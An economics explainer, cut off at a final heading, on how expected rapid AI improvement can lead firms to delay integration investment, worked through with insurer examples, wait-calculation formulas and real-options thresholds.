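# Why expected rapid AI progress may slow deployment and integration investment

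## What does it mean to put off AI investment because better AI is coming?

A firm that wants to use artificial intelligence may hold back if its managers expect much better models within a year or two, because some of what it builds around today's model would need rebuilding for the next one. Very fast improvement in a technology may therefore delay its deployment, the step at which firms bring it into regular use in their operations. Economists have discussed this kind of delay since at least the 1970s, mostly with machinery in mind.

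In an invented example, an insurer handles 400,000 home and motor claims a year. Its staff read each claim, check it against the policy, ask for missing papers and approve or refuse payment. The insurer could rebuild this process around the best AI model now on sale, which would take eighteen months and cost $10 million. It has to decide whether to begin now or wait for a better model.

### Three kinds of spending

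The answer depends on what the money buys. Part of it pays for use of the model. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Reading a 20,000-token claim file and writing a 2,000-token reply would therefore cost 24 cents, and a year's claims would cost $96,000. Even a system that goes through every file ten times would cost less than $1 million a year to run. The insurer can stop paying at any time unless it has signed a long contract. It may even gain from a new release, since Fable 5.2 is cheaper and faster than Fable 5.1.

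Most of the $10 million would go on integration investment, which covers the software connections, data, tests, training and redesigned work that make a model useful in a particular firm. The insurer has to link the model to its policy records and payment system, test it on old claims with known correct outcomes, and teach staff when to overrule it. Nearly all of this is a sunk cost, meaning that the insurer cannot recover the money if it changes its mind, for example by selling the connection to its policy database.

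The insurer might go further and reorganise, by merging two claims departments, letting experienced adjusters go, or raising the sum below which a claim needs no human approval. These changes are the slowest to reverse. The adjusters will have found other jobs, and their replacements will need time to learn the work.

Expected progress is mainly a reason to delay integration and reorganisation. It gives the insurer hardly any reason to stop its staff from using a model by subscription, since they can switch to a better one next month. A firm can therefore use a lot of AI while still putting off those investments, so a high number of AI users does not show that firms have stopped waiting.

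The rework cost is the part of the integration investment that the firm must pay again when it moves to a newer model. Not all sunk costs have to be repeated in this way. The cost of cleaning up claims records is sunk, but the next model can read those records too, whereas instructions written to work around one model's odd failings may be worthless with its successor. If the insurer knows what is coming, the rework cost gives it a reason to wait, but a sunk cost that it pays only once gives it little reason to do so.

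### The argument in four premises

1. The firm expects much better models soon.
2. Part of the integration work it does today will need redoing when they arrive.
3. The firm can postpone the investment.
4. The benefit it gives up in the meantime is smaller than the saving from waiting.

The firm does better to wait if all four conditions hold. If any fails, the firm no longer has this reason to delay, though it may have others.

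Waiting makes sense only if the better AI will arrive soon relative to the project's timescale and will be better at the firm's own work. An insurer gains nothing by waiting for a model that proves new theorems but reads a plumber's invoice no more accurately than the last one. The firm must also be able to postpone the project, and in practice it often can't. The supplier of the insurer's current claims software may end support next spring, or a rival that settles claims in an hour may be taking its customers.

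Whether the last premise holds depends on the numbers. Suppose that a much better model will appear a year after the new claims system starts work, and that moving to it would mean redoing 40% of the integration. The insurer would save $4 million by waiting. If the system would cut costs by $300,000 a month, the insurer would give up $3.6 million over the year, so waiting is slightly better. At $350,000 a month, it would give up $4.2 million and should build now. This calculation leaves out interest and much else. A fairly small error in estimating either the rework or the monthly savings would reverse the decision.

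The project would be worthwhile in both cases. At $300,000 a month, it would earn back its $10 million in under three years, yet the insurer would still be right to put it off. Waiting can therefore be right even when an investment would be profitable. Economists who treat adoption as a real option (the right, without the obligation, to invest later) reach a similar result. *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality* (Smith and Ulu, 2012) describes models in which a firm adopts a technology only when its value passes a threshold higher than break-even.

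### Where the argument comes from

Economists who study productivity had not settled what determines how quickly firms adopt new and improved technologies. In *On technological expectations*, a 1976 paper reprinted in the book *Inside the Black Box* (1983), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that it depends partly on a factor economists had neglected, which is what the people running firms expect the technology to become.

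Rosenberg reasoned by analogy with other fields, where economists had found that people who expect change behave quite differently from people who expect things to go on as they are. An observer who assumes that managers expect no change will see them pass up a machine that would clearly be profitable and conclude that they are ignorant or timid. Rosenberg held that such seemingly irrational behaviour is "often fully explained" once the observer takes into account what the managers really expect.

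Buyers have good reason for such expectations, because new technologies are known to tend to have many faults at first. Rosenberg gave the example of electric power, where some faults in new types of generating unit appeared only after a few years of operation. He quoted an estimate that a whole industry should probably build no more than about half a dozen pioneering units in the first two or three years after a major advance. On that view, most firms are right to wait, but some firm has to go first for the faults to be found.

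A government policy that speeds up innovation among machinery makers can slow sales of their machines, because buyers expect to lose more from obsolescence, the fall in an installed system's value when something better appears.

Rosenberg showed that delay can be rational, but not that any particular delay is. Expectations are hard to observe, so one can justify almost any decision afterward by assuming the right ones. Also, the power company owned its generating unit and bore the whole loss when a better one came along, whereas the insurer only rents its model. For the insurer, obsolescence mainly reduces the value of the work done around the model.

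Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, applied similar reasoning to AI in early 2024. His One Useful Thing post *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* takes its idea from space travel. A ship with present-day rockets would need 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, while a fusion-powered ship might need fewer than fifty, so a crew that left today could expect later ones to overtake it. Mollick proposed that anyone starting a long project compare the time that future AI would save with the time spent waiting for it. For nearly a decade he had helped to build games and simulations for teaching business skills, along with elaborate software for making them. By 2024 a model given a written prompt could do much of what that software did, and Mollick concluded that the work could have waited.

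That is hindsight about one person's projects, and Mollick conceded that nobody on the team could have got a good simulation from a model without first learning to build one by hand. A reader raised the stronger objection that space travellers cannot fit a new engine halfway to the star, whereas a project already under way can adopt a new model and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem. This challenges the premise about rework, because if it held for everything the insurer builds, there would be no rework cost and waiting would save nothing.

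The essay also shows how imprecise "soon" can be. Shortly before it was written, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had apparently told a group of entrepreneurs that building around GPT-4's limitations would be a mistake, because GPT-5 would fix most of them. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, according to release dates compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Better models than GPT-4 had appeared in between, but a firm that took the advice literally would have waited about a year and a half.

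### Other reasons for the same delay

An insurer that is waiting for better AI looks the same from outside as one that has stalled for another reason, because both are still running the old claims system. The two insurers differ in what would end the delay and in how they would respond to news of faster progress.

| Why the insurer has not invested | What would end the delay | Likely effect of news that a much better model is a year away |
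|---|---|---|
| It expects better AI and wants to avoid rework | The better model arrives, progress slows, or the rework cost falls | A longer delay |
| It doubts that AI can handle claims | A successful trial, its own or a rival's | Little until the model proves itself, then a shorter delay |
| It lacks skilled staff or usable data | Hiring, training, cleaner records | Little |
| Regulation forbids the change or leaves its legality unclear | A clear rule or a regulator's approval | None |
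| It cannot finance the project | Higher profits or cheaper credit | None |
| Inertia: nobody in charge wants the upheaval | A crisis, a new chief executive, lost customers | None, though it supplies a respectable excuse |

The news itself lengthens the delay only in the first row. Low deployment is therefore weak evidence that firms are waiting for better AI. The evidence would be stronger if firms put off projects when they came to expect more progress, and delayed most where they expected the most rework.

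The other causes of delay are common enough to explain much of it without expectations of better AI. Amara's law holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the short-run error to friction within and between organisations. It argues that early forecasters usually understood the technology but did not think through how firms with uneven routines and conflicting interests would adopt it. Such friction delays adoption without anyone choosing to wait. Existing skills can also delay adoption. Hoppe's survey *Timing of New Technology Adoption* covers economic models in which each generation of a technology needs its own skills, so people who are good at the old one gain less from switching.

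Doubt about today's models is the hardest reason for not investing to separate from waiting for better ones, because a sensible manager may have both. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The insurer might get a similar result from its own trial. If the project would lose money with today's model, the insurer should decline it whatever it expects next year. Rosenberg's argument applies only if the project would already be profitable with today's model.

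### How fast AI is improving

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by late 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. METR (2026) had found a doubling about every seven months in its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. Over a firm's eighteen-month project, the horizon would grow about sixfold at the older pace and thirty-two-fold at the newer one.

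These horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is fairly reassuring here, since a firm choosing when to build cares more about the rate of improvement than the exact level.

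Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Progress shows signs of accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR examined progress at Anthropic and estimated the recent rate at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

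If the insurer had started its eighteen-month project in mid-December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 led the index, it would have finished in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's list, eleven more models had held the record by then, and the top score had risen from about 143 to 162. Some of the gains were tiny (GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points), and no firm would rebuild anything for them. But a firm might rebuild for the total gain of nearly twenty points.

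Whether such gains carry over to ordinary work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of AI's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam mainly criticizes extrapolation from METR's chart, and research at two AI companies differs from insurance claims handling. Still, an insurer's work is closer to that research than to a benchmark, because its files are messy and a system that gets only half of them right is of no use.

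How much a newer model helps depends on the task. Mowshowitz, who admires the newest models, thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage appears on difficult, complex or long tasks. So the insurer could have good reason to wait with its hardest claims, such as a disputed house fire with six sets of documents, but probably has none to wait with its simplest, such as a cracked windscreen. It can check this cheaply by running the same few hundred old claims through each new model and counting how many more come out right.

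## When does waiting pay if progress is predictable?

Even if the insurer's managers knew exactly when each future model would appear and how much money it would save them, they would still have to choose between building now and waiting. Scientists have faced a simpler version of this choice with computations that take years to run. A half-finished computation is usually worth nothing, so the scientist only has to find the starting date that gives the earliest finish.

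### The wait calculation

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, answered this for a scientist whose fixed budget buys one computer. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that would take N months on a computer bought today would then take N × 2^(−s/18) months on one bought s months from now. Counting the wait, the job finishes after

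s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

A longer wait increases the first term and shrinks the second. Computers get faster by about 3.85% a month (ln 2 divided by 18, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693), so waiting one month shortens the job by about 3.85% of N. This makes up for the lost month only if N is greater than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Any shorter job finishes earliest if the scientist starts it at once.

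If a job would take more than 26 months on today's computer, the scientist should wait until a new computer could run it in 26 months. After that, each further month of waiting shortens the run by less than a month. Setting the derivative of the finishing time to zero gives the best wait as 26 × ln(N/26) months, where N is the running time in months on today's computer. For a job of 41.2 months, the best wait is one year. The scientist then buys a new computer and runs the job for 26 months, finishing about three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

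So even very fast progress may give no reason to wait. A commenter on Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, recalled a computation that ran for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982. Years later, a $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours. Under the 26-month rule, starting in 1982 was still right, because the job was finished long before the faster computer existed.

The rule also depends on the trend continuing. *Simulations* (2012) uses the same formula to identify problems that scientists should leave for later computers, but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. A scientist who is still waiting when it fails will have delayed the work for no benefit.

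The name "wait calculation" comes from space travel. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked when a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away, if ships keep getting faster. People may keep putting off the trip because a later, faster ship could overtake them. Kennedy called this an incentive trap, and showed that there is a best time to leave and that no later ship will overtake a crew that leaves then.

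In one of Kennedy's examples, the trip would take 12,000 years at first, and the speed of ships doubles every century. A crew that waits 690 years can make the trip in 100 years, arriving after 790. Kennedy's best plan, which Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes, is to wait about 635 years and travel for 145, arriving after 780. The crew that leaves later has a faster ship but arrives ten years after the other one. The computing formula gives almost the same answer, since with a doubling time of 100 years the crew should leave once the trip takes 100/ln 2, or about 144 years. (Kennedy's growth rate for this plan was 1.4% a year. That fits if it refers to the ship's energy, because speed grows only with the square root of energy.)

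In both calculations, progress does not depend on what the traveller or scientist does. The reader with the 1982 computation objected that if everyone waited for faster computers, the sales that pay for developing them would collapse. A single insurer can ignore this effect, but it might matter if most firms waited.

### Projects that can change models midway

On One Useful Thing, Mollick proposed testing whether better AI would save an AI project more time than the wait for it would take. Mollick gave no formula, but the one for computing projects shows how hard this test is to pass. If AI doubled the speed of integration work every year, waiting would save time only on projects longer than the critical length of 12/ln 2, or 17.3 months, so the large insurer's eighteen-month project would barely qualify. The insurer would do best to wait about three weeks, and its new claims system would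 then be ready less than half a day sooner.

One objection is that a project already under way, unlike a starship, can adopt a new model. The computing rule assumes that the scientist keeps one computer until the job is done. Under that assumption, the best plan for the 41.2-month job takes 38 months, including the wait. If the scientist could instead switch to the newest computer at every moment, without expense or delay, the job would take less than 25 months if it started now. Waiting would then never finish the job sooner, because even slow work done today leaves less to do later.

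AI developers face a version of this problem when they decide how long to train a model. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* applies the wait calculation to that decision. If hardware progress were the only reason to wait, the longest run worth starting would last about 3.55 years. But developers' budgets are also growing fast, so a developer who waits can spend more. That cuts the limit to about nine months, and better training algorithms cut it further. With all three factors included, the paper puts the limit at less than 3 months if the developer cannot upgrade the hardware during training, and at less than 1.2 years if it can.

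Real developers may not reason this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the limit on training length against actual training runs. A reply defended the limit as a rough upper bound, but accepted that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

People can also start one part of a project now and leave another for later. A reader of One Useful Thing who had been writing a novel stopped drafting scenes and worked on the plot, themes and characters instead. The reader expected a later model to write the scenes well, but thought AI was much further from handling the structure of a whole book. An insurer could likewise clean up its claims records now and write model-specific instructions later.

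The wait calculation leaves out what a firm gains by deploying early. A claims system built on today's model saves money every month until a better one replaces it, whereas a computation gives no result until it ends. The firm therefore has to compare profits instead of finishing dates.

### A three-year example

Suppose a smaller insurer would pay $1.0 million to integrate a claims system. Today's model would save it $0.8 million a year. A better model, due in exactly one year, would save $1.6 million a year. The insurer expects to use the system for three years in all. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that integration takes no time and costs the same next year, and that the insurer values money next year as much as money today. Its choices are as follows.

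| Plan | Savings over three years | Integration investment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now and keep today's model | $2.4m | $1.0m | $1.4m |
| Wait a year, then deploy the better model | $3.2m | $1.0m | $2.2m |
| Deploy now and rebuild everything after a year | $4.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Deploy now and rebuild after a year, with half the work reusable | $4.0m | $1.5m | $2.5m |

If the insurer would have to keep whatever it built today, it should clearly wait. The choice is closer if it can rebuild. Waiting is $0.2 million better than deploying now if everything must be rebuilt, but deploying now is $0.3 million better if half of the work carries over. Both cases involve the same two models, so the difference comes entirely from the rework cost.

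Waiting beats deploying now and rebuilding later only when the interim saving is less than the rework cost. Under both plans, the insurer pays for one complete integration and runs the better model in the second and third years, so these amounts cancel. The plans differ only in the $0.8 million that the insurer saves in the first year by deploying now and the rework cost that it pays when it switches. The insurer should therefore deploy now if rework costs less than $0.8 million, which is the case if more than a fifth of the work is reusable.

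The next model's quality is not part of this rule and matters only for deciding whether to rebuild at all. If the insurer would have to redo everything, the next model must save at least $1.3 million a year to justify switching, which is an extra $0.5 million in each of the two remaining years. At that level, waiting is $0.2 million better than deploying now. The advantage would be the same if the next model saved $16 million a year, because an insurer that had deployed early could rebuild and get the same benefit.

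The next model's release date matters more than how much better it will be. At $0.8 million a year, today's system would earn back a $1.0 million rework cost in fifteen months. If the next model is more than fifteen months away, the insurer should build now and rebuild later, as long as enough time then remains for the rebuild to pay for itself. News that a model will arrive sooner can therefore lead a firm to wait longer, while news that it will be even better may not.

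In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works at a firm that invests in AI, models a company that can deploy now, wait, or run a limited pilot without deploying fully. If it deploys now, it cannot pay to rebuild later, but its system captures a fixed share of any later progress at no extra cost. In this setup, if that share is small, faster progress can make deploying now less attractive relative to waiting.

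If the smaller insurer could not rebuild its system, the system would have to capture at least half of the next model's extra savings to make deploying now as good as waiting. That share would rise to three-quarters if the next model saved $2.4 million a year instead of $1.6 million. The faster AI improves, the more a firm loses by deploying early, unless it can rebuild. Being able to rebuild limits the loss to the rework cost minus what the firm saves in the meantime.

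Interest adds a little to the case for waiting, because the insurer can keep its $1.0 million for another year. At an interest rate of 10%, that is worth $0.1 million, so the interim saving would have to exceed the rework cost by $0.1 million to justify building now. If half the work is reusable, the insurer would need to save $0.6 million in the first year. It would still save enough, so it should build now.

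### When a firm would wait forever

The example has only one better model, but in reality another will follow, and the insurer might have the same reason to wait next year. Carol (1972), in *An Investment Paradox*, described this problem for firms replacing machinery. If machines improve fast enough, waiting another year may always bring a larger gain than buying now, so no year ever seems a good time to buy.

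In a simple model, a firm can adopt AI only once, at a cost I, and must then keep the same system forever. The yearly benefit from adopting, b, grows at a rate g until the firm adopts, then stays fixed. The firm discounts future money at a rate r, the return it could earn on other investments. A benefit of b every year forever is worth b/r today, so adopting now is worth b/r − I.

If the firm waits a little longer, it gives up b for each year of waiting. In return, the system it will eventually buy becomes more valuable, at a rate of g × b/r a year, and it earns rI a year on the money it has not yet spent. It should adopt when the loss from waiting has grown to equal these two gains:

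b = rI + gb/r, which gives b = rI/(1 − g/r).

The firm's adoption threshold is the level of benefit at which investing becomes better than waiting. Suppose the system costs $1 million and the discount rate is 10%. Without progress, the firm should adopt once the benefit is $100,000 a year, which just covers the return it could earn elsewhere. If the benefit grows by 5% a year, the threshold is $200,000, and at 8% it is $500,000. A firm that starts with a benefit of $100,000 would wait about 14 years at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one. So faster progress delays adoption here, even though the benefit reaches any given level sooner.

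As g approaches r, the threshold rises without limit. If g equals or exceeds r, the value of the system the firm could buy grows at least as fast as money invested elsewhere, so the firm always does better to wait another year. It therefore never adopts and earns nothing from AI. The smaller insurer's savings double in a year, a growth rate far above any ordinary discount rate, so it would process claims by hand forever if it could adopt only once and had no end date.

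Faster progress gives the firm a reason to wait partly because the model assumes that the system stops improving once the firm has bought it. In Tewari's continuous-time version of the model, the benefit from an installed system keeps growing with the frontier, meaning the best AI that buyers can get. Without uncertainty, and with growth below the discount rate, the threshold is then rI. In the example, the firm would adopt at $100,000 a year whether progress was slow or fast, because it would still benefit from the faster growth after buying.

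The other questionable assumption is that the firm can adopt only once. This greatly raises the opportunity cost of adopting now, because a firm that buys today's system gives up every later one. A firm that can upgrade gives up much less, because it can use today's system for a while, then pay for the rework and move to a better one.

Economists disagree about how much reason a firm has to wait when it can switch technologies several times. In *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998) studied a firm that does not know when improvements will come or how large they will be. If the firm can adopt only once, it should wait longer than under the ordinary net-present-value rule, which compares discounted benefits with costs and ignores the value of waiting. They found that a firm with several switches should follow the ordinary rule for all but the last. But according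 to Hoppe's survey, Ulrich Doraszelski later showed that the threshold for adopting stays above the ordinary one for any finite number of switches. In these models, the chance to upgrade therefore weakens the reason to wait but does not remove it.

### How often to upgrade

A firm that can upgrade as often as it likes must choose how often to do so. Suppose the yearly benefit available from the newest AI rises by *a* dollars every year. Each upgrade costs the firm *I*, which is the rework cost because the firm already has a system. If it upgrades every *T* years, it spends an average of *I/T* a year.

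It also loses money between upgrades, because its system falls behind the frontier. Just after an upgrade the gap is zero, and just before the next one the firm is missing out on aT a year. The average gap is aT/2, so the total yearly cost of rework and missed savings is

I/T + aT/2.

Upgrading less often reduces the first part and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives a/2 = I/T², so the best interval is

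T = √(2I/a).

Suppose an upgrade costs $2 million and the annual savings available from the latest technology rise by $1 million each year. The firm should then upgrade every two years. Upgrade spending and missed savings average $2 million a year on that schedule, compared with $2.5 million if it upgrades every year or every four years. If the available savings instead rise by $4 million each year, the best interval falls to one year, and average upgrade spending doubles from $1 million to $2 million a year. Faster progress can therefore increase integration investment, which is the opposite of the result for a firm that can adopt only once.

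The gap at which the firm upgrades also grows, from $2 million a year in the slow case to $4 million in the fast one, so the firm passes up improvements that it would once have paid for. But the gap opens four times as fast, so the firm reaches the higher threshold in half the time. In *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984), Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman found that a firm should buy once its lag behind the best technology passes a threshold, and they argued that this threshold always rises when technology changes faster. In *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, Kornish (1999) found an error in their proof and gave a numerical counterexample. The threshold rises under the simple formula, but it may not in every case.

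The formula assumes that the firm upgrades at equal intervals. According to *A Paradox in Equipment Replacement under Technological Improvement* (Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith, 2001), Edwin Elton and Martin Gruber showed in 1976 that equal intervals are best for machines that improve by a steady amount. Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith instead modeled progress that cuts all costs by the same percentage each period. They reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of faster progress, which in their model means that firms should replace equipment less often.

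The reason is that progress in their model lowers the cost of running and maintaining the machine a firm already has, so the firm benefits without replacing it. Hritonenko and Yatsenko (2007), in *Optimal equipment replacement without paradoxes*, responded with a model that separates out progress embodied in new equipment, which a firm gets only by buying that equipment. There, faster embodied progress shortens the best lifetime for equipment.

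Some AI improvements reach the system a firm already uses, while others require an upgrade. If a developer cuts the price of a model that the insurer already uses, the insurer saves money without rebuilding anything and has less reason to upgrade. If a new model can assess disputed house fires only after the insurer redesigns its process, the insurer has a reason to upgrade sooner. The upgrade formula applies only to the second kind of improvement, so *a* should exclude gains that reach the old system anyway.

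There is also a limit to how often a firm can upgrade. The large insurer's integration project takes eighteen months. If a rebuild took as long, upgrading every year would mean starting each rebuild before finishing the previous one. Once the insurer is upgrading as often as it can, faster progress would only widen the gap between its system and the frontier.

A firm that has not yet deployed anything can use the interim-saving rule to decide when to begin. It should wait as long as a system built now would save less before the next rebuild than the rework would cost. As models improve, these savings grow, and they will eventually exceed the rework cost unless it grows equally fast. The firm should then deploy, however much better the next model will be.

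For the smaller insurer this takes only a year. Suppose it has waited and the model that saves $1.6 million a year has arrived, with another that will save $3.2 million a year due a year later. Waiting again would mean giving up $1.6 million to avoid $1.0 million of rework, so it should deploy. If the insurer had known about the third model from the start, it would have had no reason to wait even for the second. It could have deployed at once, skipped the second model and rebuilt for the third, for a net gain of $2.8 million over the three years, the same as if it had waited a year, deployed the second model and then rebuilt for the third.

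## How does uncertainty about future models change the decision?

So far the insurer has known when each model would arrive and how much it would save. In practice its managers have to guess both, and next year they can guess better. They might therefore wait to learn more before spending money they cannot get back.

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* starts from the premise that firms can postpone most investments but cannot recover the money once they spend it. The ability to wait is called a real option, after the stock option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. An insurer that can spend $1 million on a claims system whenever it likes has a real option. It gives up that option when it invests, so the system must be worth at least $1 million plus the value of the option.

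### Why breaking even is not enough

Suppose the smaller insurer cannot tell how many claims its $1.0 million system would settle without human help. It thinks the system is equally likely to save $1.6 million or $0.6 million over its life, and that other insurers' results will show which within a year. The average saving is $1.1 million, so investing now has an expected gain of $0.1 million. If the insurer waits, it will invest only if the results point to the higher saving, so it gains $0.6 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $0.3 million. The difference of $0.2 million is the option value of waiting. The insurer should wait unless the delay would cost more than that.

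Waiting gains $0.2 million more on average than investing now only because it lets the insurer avoid the bad outcome, in which it would have lost $0.4 million. If the good outcome were worth $3.0 million, investing now would gain $0.8 million on average and waiting would gain $1.0 million, so the difference would still be $0.2 million. If the bad outcome were worth $0.4 million instead of $0.6 million, the difference would rise to $0.3 million.

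Real projects have many possible outcomes, and news about them keeps arriving. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived a rule for this case, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made it standard in a 1994 textbook. The firm should invest once the project's value reaches

V* = Iβ/(β − 1).

Here I is the sunk cost. The project's value, V, is what its future earnings would be worth today if the firm invested now, and V* is the value at which it should invest. The number β is the positive root of

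½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0,

where r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of V's yearly percentage changes. The payout rate, δ, is the share of the project's value that the firm gives up by waiting a year, mainly the savings it would have made. On average, V grows by r − δ a year. As long as δ is positive, β is greater than 1, so the threshold is above the cost. More volatility brings β closer to 1 and raises the threshold.

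If r and δ are both 4%, V has no average growth and the equation simplifies to β(β − 1) = 2r/σ². At 20% volatility, β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm invests. At 40% volatility, β is about 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. McDonald and Siegel also found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm could do best by waiting until a project is worth twice its cost.

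A project worth exactly its cost earns nothing for a firm that invests today, but the right to invest in it later can still be valuable. The 1982 version of McDonald and Siegel's paper gives an example in which this right is worth 25 cents per dollar of project cost. Even if the project's value falls by 5% a year on average, the right is still worth 6.3 cents. The firm may never use the right, though. At 20% volatility and with no average growth, a project that only breaks even today has a 50% chance of ever reaching twice its cost.

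*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) compares choosing an investment threshold to setting a price. A firm that sets a higher threshold gains more when it invests but has to wait longer, just as a shop that charges more earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales.

### Faster progress and greater uncertainty

AI's rapid improvement is one reason to wait, and uncertainty about how quickly it will improve is another. The formula gives the following thresholds at a 4% interest rate, as multiples of the project's cost.

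| Volatility | No average growth in V | V grows by 2% a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 6.7 |

One firm may wait to invest until a project is worth twice its cost because it is certain of 2% growth in that value. Another may set the same threshold because it expects no growth but faces 20% volatility. If both learned for certain that growth would match their expectations, the second firm would no longer have a reason to wait, but the first firm's reason would be unchanged.

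As in the models without uncertainty, the effect of growth depends on whether the installed system benefits from it. Suppose the system costs $1.0 million and volatility is 20%. With no average growth, the insurer should adopt once the system would save $80,000 a year. With 2% growth, this threshold rises to about $137,000 if the system's savings stay fixed after purchase, but falls to about $68,000 if they keep rising and falling with the frontier. More uncertainty raises the threshold in both cases.

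Tewari separated the two effects by widening the range of possible future models while keeping the average the same. This did not change the expected value of deploying now, because good and bad surprises cancelled out. But it raised the value of waiting, since a firm that has waited can decline to deploy if the next model disappoints. Wider uncertainty has this effect only if the firm would decline in some cases. The option to decline has no value to the insurer if it would deploy next year even with the worst model it can imagine.

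That condition matters for AI because the best available models rarely get worse. If an insurer's project is profitable with today's model, it will probably still be profitable next year. The insurer may have good reason to wait to commit if it is unsure how well the system will work or how many claims will come in. Uncertainty about how much better the next model will be is a weaker reason to wait, unless the size of the improvement affects what the insurer would have to rebuild.

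### The bad news principle

Ben Bernanke stated the general point in a 1983 article. As Maoz (2004) explains in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, a firm's willingness to invest now depends on how bad the possible bad news is, not on how good the good news might be. A firm that invests now and one that waits for good news will both collect the profits after it arrives. Their results differ only before then, when the first earns whatever the project yields in bad conditions and the second delays paying for it.

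Maoz concluded from this that a regulation limiting only very high profits makes a project less valuable but need not change the threshold at which a firm should invest. The threshold stays the same if the limit applies only to profits above it.

Bernanke set out the underlying rule in an earlier version, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). A firm should invest if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. The size of the mistake is the amount the firm would then pay to have its option back. Bernanke suggested applying the rule to, among other cases, a firm deciding whether to buy a computer now or wait for a better and cheaper one.

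Under the rule, uncertainty affects the firm's decision only if the firm can soon reduce it by waiting. Expert disagreement about AI in the 2040s gives an insurer no reason to delay until spring, but a major model due in March may. According to Hoppe's survey, Thijssen and colleagues similarly found that a firm should wait for more evidence when free evidence arrives faster.

An insurer that has already installed an AI system benefits from the release of a better model if that model works with the system's existing connections and instructions. If the insurer would have to rebuild the system to use the new model, some of the money it spent on the system was wasted.

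In the three-year example, the better model was certain to arrive after a year. Suppose instead that it may arrive then or not at all during the three years. Deploying now earns the insurer $0.8 million in the first year either way. The insurer should compare this with the loss it would suffer if the model arrived, multiplied by the probability that it arrives.

| If the better model arrives, the insurer | Loss from having built early | Waiting is better if the chance of arrival exceeds |
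|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds, with half the work reusable | $0.5m | No chance is high enough |
| Rebuilds everything | $1.0m | 80% |
| Cannot rebuild, and misses savings of $1.6m a year instead of $0.8m | $1.6m | 50% |
| Cannot rebuild, and misses savings of $2.4m a year instead of $0.8m | $3.2m | 25% |

For an insurer that cannot rebuild, even a fairly small chance of a very good model can justify waiting.

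Doubt about whether the model will arrive makes waiting less attractive. When its arrival was certain and the insurer had to rebuild everything, waiting was better by $0.2 million. If the chance that it arrives is 70%, deploying now is better by $0.1 million. This is consistent with the threshold formula, because the possibility that the model never arrives also lowers the expected rate of progress.

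The insurer might also regret its choice of supplier. Bernanke modeled an economy that has to choose between energy-using and energy-saving machines without knowing whether a cartel will keep energy expensive. Investors may wait until the cartel's future is clearer, even though both kinds of machine earn something in either case and idle money earns nothing. A rise in every return can even stop investment, because investors then have more to lose from choosing wrongly. This could happen if energy-using machines became a thousand times more profitable without the cartel but only ten times more profitable with it, while energy-saving machines became a hundred times more profitable either way. An insurer might likewise put off choosing between two incompatible AI systems, although both are profitable and improving.

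### When better models arrive at random

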